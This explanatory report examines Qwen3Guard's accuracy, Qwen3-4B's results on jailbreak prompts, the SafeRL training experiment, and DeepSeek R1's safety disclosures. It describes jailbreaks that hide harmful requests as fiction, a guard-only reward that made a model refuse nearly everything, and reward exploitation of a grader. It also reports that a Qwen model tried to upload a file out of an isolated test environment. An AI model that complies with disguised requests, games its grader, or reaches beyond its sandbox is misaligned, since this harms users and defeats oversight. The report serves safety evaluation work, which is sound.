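Qwen3Guard-8B was much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, and its accuracy hardly changed when Young varied the instructions given to it. But its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study, the largest drop of any guard tested.

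| Guard model | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | Harmless prompts correctly allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 |

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they handle new prompts. That can mislead here because a guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, so one that blocks many prompts of every kind will score well. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored best on the new prompts but also blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B is a more informative comparison because it caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard while blocking only slightly more harmless prompts. Its 13-point lead exceeds the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set.

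The cause of the drop is less certain. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts or very similar ones, and the Qwen Team does not describe any check for such overlap. But Young concedes that the results cannot prove this explanation. The new prompts were also harder because they hid their purpose behind ordinary-looking requests. Young mentions only safe and unsafe labels when describing the scoring, so it is unclear how "controversial" verdicts were counted. If they were counted as safe, strict mode might have done better.

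A larger test produced even lower scores. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew safety rules from 17 regulations and policy documents and used them to write test items in 13 language settings. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 61 on simple queries, 8 on more elaborate ones and 6 on responses. It caught 44%, 4% and 3% of the harmful items in those sets, respectively. The low scores on the two harder sets came from missed harm, since it raised almost no false alarms there. The harmful responses came from Qwen3-8B, a model that Qwen3Guard's users might well want it to supervise.

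Zhao and colleagues also ran the guards on six older multilingual benchmarks, where Qwen3Guard averaged 69 and PolyGuard averaged 77. The Qwen Team had named one of these, PolyGuardPrompts, among its tests but left it out of its results tables. Qwen3Guard scored 85 on that benchmark's prompts, and PolyGuard scored 89.

Some of BabelSafe's rules concern the duties of companies that build or deploy AI, which Alibaba's nine categories were never designed to cover, so the scores don't mean that Qwen3Guard misses 96% of dangerous requests in everyday use. Five language models supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with them about 82% of the time. Other guards also did badly on the elaborate queries, with Llama Guard 3 scoring 6 and OpenAI's moderation service scoring 0. The highest-scoring existing guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, reached 84, but it received the relevant rule with each query.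 Qwen3Guard worked only from its built-in policy, so a company that must enforce rules outside the nine categories would need to train it further or use another tool.

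## What the Qwen3Guard report disclosed about Qwen3 itself

The Qwen Team also used Qwen3Guard to train a safer version of Qwen3-4B, one of the eight models released in April 2025. To show that the training worked, the team had to measure the original model's safety as a baseline. Alibaba's launch documents for Qwen3 had included no such measurement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provided this one about five months later.

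### How Qwen3-4B handled hostile prompts

The team tested the model on WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Two other models judged the responses. The safety rate is the share of responses that a judge labels safe.

One judge was Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of Alibaba's flagship. It labelled less than half of Qwen3-4B's responses safe, 47.5% when the model answered directly and 43.8% when it reasoned first. WildGuard, a guard model from outside Alibaba, labelled 64.7% and 59.0% safe, respectively.

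Both judges rated the model less safe with thinking mode on, by roughly four to six points. The drop is probably real, since with 2,210 prompts chance could move each figure by about two points either way. The model's refusal rate also fell, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Developers who turn on thinking mode to get better answers may therefore get a less cautious model. Alibaba did not mention this when it promoted the feature in April.

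The Qwen3Guard report does not specify whether the safety rate includes the benign prompts. If the rate does include them, and every benign prompt got a safe response, the safety rate on the harmful prompts alone, as scored by the Qwen judge, would be about 42% without reasoning and 38% with it.

### What these prompts can and cannot show

WildJailbreak's test prompts disguise their purpose, for example with a fictional scene or an innocent-sounding reason. A model that refuses a plain request for help with fraud may comply when the same request is written as dialogue for a novel. Such prompts are a good way to estimate what a determined person could get a model to do. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because someone running Qwen3-4B at home can try as many disguises as they like.

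These safety rates are a poor measure of ordinary use, because nine in ten prompts in the set are harmful, while most people ask a chatbot for recipes, code or help with an email. Qwen3-4B's safety rate of 47.5% does not mean that half of what it writes is dangerous. It also does not show how the model responds to harmful requests in plain words, which are easier to recognise.

The team also didn't test any other developer's chat model, so a reader can't tell whether Qwen3-4B is worse than other models of its size. The harmful-response rates that Alibaba published for Qwen2 in 2024 aren't comparable, because they came from different prompts and a model 18 times larger. The report doesn't break the results down by type of harm either, so a developer can't tell whether Qwen3-4B does worse on, for example, insults or weapons.

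### Training the model with the guard's verdicts

For the experiment, the team took plain and disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's training set and had Qwen3-4B answer each eight times with reasoning and eight times without. For each mode, it discarded prompts whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, since the model could learn nothing from comparing them. This left about 13,700 samples with reasoning and 6,700 without, which suggests that the model's behaviour was less consistent when it reasoned.

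The team then applied reinforcement learning, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen supplying the reward. It tried two versions of the reward:

- **Guard only.** A response earned 1 point if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" content earned nothing.
- **Hybrid.** A separate model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, scored how helpful the response was. An unsafe response received −10 or less however helpful it was, and a refusal received −5 or less. Any other response kept its helpfulness score.

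The hybrid reward was highest for a safe and useful reply, lower for a refusal, and lowest for a harmful answer. The table gives the results in percent. GPQA is a test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Reasoning | Safe (Qwen judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | Off | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | Off | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 42.0 |
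| Hybrid reward | Off | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 40.8 |
| Original Qwen3-4B | On | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | On | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | On | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe, but only because it refused nearly everything. The hybrid reward avoided this problem. The team released the model trained with the hybrid reward as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL on 30 September 2025, according to Qwen's release log.

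About 90% of the test prompts are harmful, so the hybrid version's low refusal rate means that it usually responded with something other than a refusal, such as general information or a lawful alternative. The formula penalises every refusal the guard detects, although Qwen's model card for SafeRL describes the penalty as one for "unnecessary refusals". Because the training prompts all came from harmful categories, the training discouraged flat refusals even of requests that most people would want a model to turn down.

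This can be a sensible choice, because a supportive reply helps someone who asks about self-harm more than a one-line refusal does. But it depends on whether the guard can distinguish a harmless partial answer from a harmful one.

### How much safer the model became

The Qwen Team's summary of the findings uses WildGuard's figures, in which the safety rate rose from about 60% to over 97%. By the Qwen judge's figures, it rose from the mid-forties to about 85%, which is still a large improvement. WildGuard labelled 1.9% of the new model's responses unsafe without reasoning and 2.6% with it. The Qwen judge labelled 13.5% and 16.6% unsafe, roughly seven times as many.

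The team published both sets of figures, including the less favourable ones, in its results table and model card. But someone who reads only the summary will think the problem is almost solved. The team reports no human check of the responses to show which judge was more accurate. One might have expected the Qwen judge to be more generous, since an earlier version of the same model had helped label the guard's training data.

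The hybrid reward may explain some of the remaining failures. The guard-only reward counted "controversial" responses as failures, but the Qwen3Guard report does not define what counts as unsafe in the hybrid formula. If only the "unsafe" label triggered the penalty, the model could have kept giving "controversial" responses without being penalized.

The team was right not to use Qwen3Guard as a judge, because a model trained to satisfy a grader can learn to exploit that grader's mistakes. It was less careful in taking both the training and the test prompts from WildJailbreak. SafeRL may have become good at spotting the ways that collection disguises harmful requests without becoming equally resistant to others. The results table includes no safety test from another source.

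Making the model safer also lowered some of its scores, mostly in thinking mode. GPQA fell from 55.9 to 51.2, a mathematics score fell from 65.6 to 63.5, and a coding score fell by about one point. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard's general questions rose from 13.7% to 16.6%. In non-thinking mode, every change was close to one point. The Qwen3Guard report concluded that SafeRL "retains high general capability", which is fair overall, though a developer building a science tutor might not want to lose almost five points on GPQA. The report gives no margins of error, so some of that loss may be due to chance.

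### Comparison with a safety-focused model card

The best safety documentation from other developers, such as OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, covers several subjects that Alibaba did not cover in April. The Qwen3Guard release later covered some of them.

| Usual content of a safety-focused card | What the Qwen3Guard release added | Qwen3 chat models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | Nine categories, written for the guard | None directly |
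| Safety results for each model | Overall safety and refusal rates | Qwen3-4B |
| Safety measures, with results before and after | The SafeRL experiment | Qwen3-4B |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Nothing | None |
| Testing by outside organisations | Nothing | None |
| Levels of risk that would stop a release | Nothing | None |

Alibaba's disclosures were strongest on safety measures. It explained how it trained SafeRL, gave figures from before and after the training, and included a version of the experiment that went wrong. Few of the companies in the 2025 transparency index had disclosed how well their safety measures worked. But SafeRL is a new model, so readers can't learn from the experiment what safety training, if any, the original eight models received.

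The nine categories help readers understand Qwen3Guard's verdicts. A safety-focused card would also give the chat model's results in each category, as Alibaba did for Qwen2 in four areas.

Results for Qwen3-4B are weak evidence about the other seven models. The flagship has almost 60 times as many parameters and went through a different training process. It might refuse more often because it recognises disguised requests better, or it might give more detailed help when it fails to refuse. The same uncertainty applies to the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the easiest to put on a phone. Qwen's release page lists no SafeRL version in any size other than 4B.

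Qwen3Guard is a safety measure, but people who download Qwen3 don't have to run it. The licence doesn't require it, and it takes extra memory and computing time. A company that wants to protect its customers has a good reason to install it, but someone who wants help with a crime will leave it out. The figures for Qwen3 on its own are the relevant ones for that person's use of the model.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

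DeepSeek made a much fuller disclosure in the same month, September 2025, when *Nature* published a paper on its reasoning model R1 with a safety evaluation in the supplement. DeepSeek had released R1's weights in January, so its delay was about three months longer than Alibaba's.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training that used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It acknowledges that jailbreaks can lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that further training by users could weaken its protections. It rates the model's safety on its own as "moderate", similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024.

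DeepSeek tested R1 both on its own, as anyone could download it, and with a risk control system. That system uses a keyword list to flag suspicious conversations, which a second model, DeepSeek-V3, then reviews. Running R1 with this system is comparable to running Qwen3 with a guard.

| Test | R1 alone (%) | R1 with risk control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety score on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 |
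| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2 | 85.9 |
| Unsafe responses to DeepSeek's own questions (lower is safer) | 25.2 | 8.5 |
| Unsafe responses to those questions with jailbreaks added (lower is safer) | 85.9 | 4.3 |

The last row is worse than anything Alibaba reported for Qwen3-4B, though the two tests used different prompts and judges, so they do not show which model is safer. DeepSeek published the result anyway, and developers can take it as a clear warning against deploying R1 unprotected. DeepSeek also disclosed a drawback of the risk control system, which is that R1 and the system together rejected 87.3% of the questions when jailbreaks were added. *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reports that DeepSeek advised developers who use open models to add similar protections.

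DeepSeek's own test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, spread over 28 types of harm. A version of GPT-4o judged the responses, and its labels agreed with human assessments in over 95% of sampled cases. DeepSeek ran rival models through the same test, including Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B, which gave unsafe responses to 13.8% of the questions, and to 29.7% once jailbreaks were added. DeepSeek broke the 13.8% down into four broad categories of harm, which is more detail than Alibaba gave about where Qwen3-4B failed.

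DeepSeek's evaluation also had gaps. It covered R1 and DeepSeek-V3 but not the smaller models distilled from R1, some of which were built on Qwen. Its questions covered harmful content in general and did not measure how much R1 could help an expert or a novice build a biological weapon. It included no risk threshold that would have stopped the release. On these points DeepSeek was no further along than Alibaba. But DeepSeek did test its main model directly, compare it with competitors and state the risks in its own words, and Alibaba could have done the same for the Qwen3 flagship.

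### Alibaba's later documentation

Alibaba now has a web page, *Model Governance*, that lists six principles for governing its models, including safety and reliability, and names a "Safety Evaluation Phase" as one of five parts of its work on safety and alignment. The heading shows that Alibaba regards evaluation as part of its process, but a developer choosing a model needs to know which tests a particular version went through and how it scored.

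Most of the page sets rules for users. It forbids using Qwen for child abuse material, fraud, human trafficking and unauthorised surveillance, among other things, and tells users to have a qualified professional review decisions in fields such as medicine and law. On its own services, Alibaba enforces these rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and can limit accounts or cut off access. It cannot enforce them this way on downloaded copies.

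The documentation for individual models has not improved steadily. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the launch post for that model in early 2026, opened with results in reasoning, coding, agent tasks and image understanding. Alibaba disclosed fewer basic details about Qwen3.7-Max, a later closed model, than it had about Qwen3. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

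*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that in August 2026 Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card for its next flagship, even though it was offering the weights under a custom licence. Alibaba had published both for the Qwen3 flagship within about two weeks of its release.

Outsiders continued to find problems after release. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its account calls for some caution, but anyone with the weights can try to repeat the test.

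Alibaba said more about severe risks when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. According to Stan, the company said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's ability to attack computer systems, but had kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also said it had added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no mention of evaluations for such risks.

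This is a real change because Alibaba named specific dangers and described what it had done about them. Its statements describe training steps, but not how much those steps reduced the model's ability to help an attacker. Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, so outsiders can test the model only through Alibaba's services.

TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model for local use, in early December 2026. Alibaba's statements in November concerned Qwen4-Max, so developers should not assume that the smaller model had the same data removed or the same safety training.
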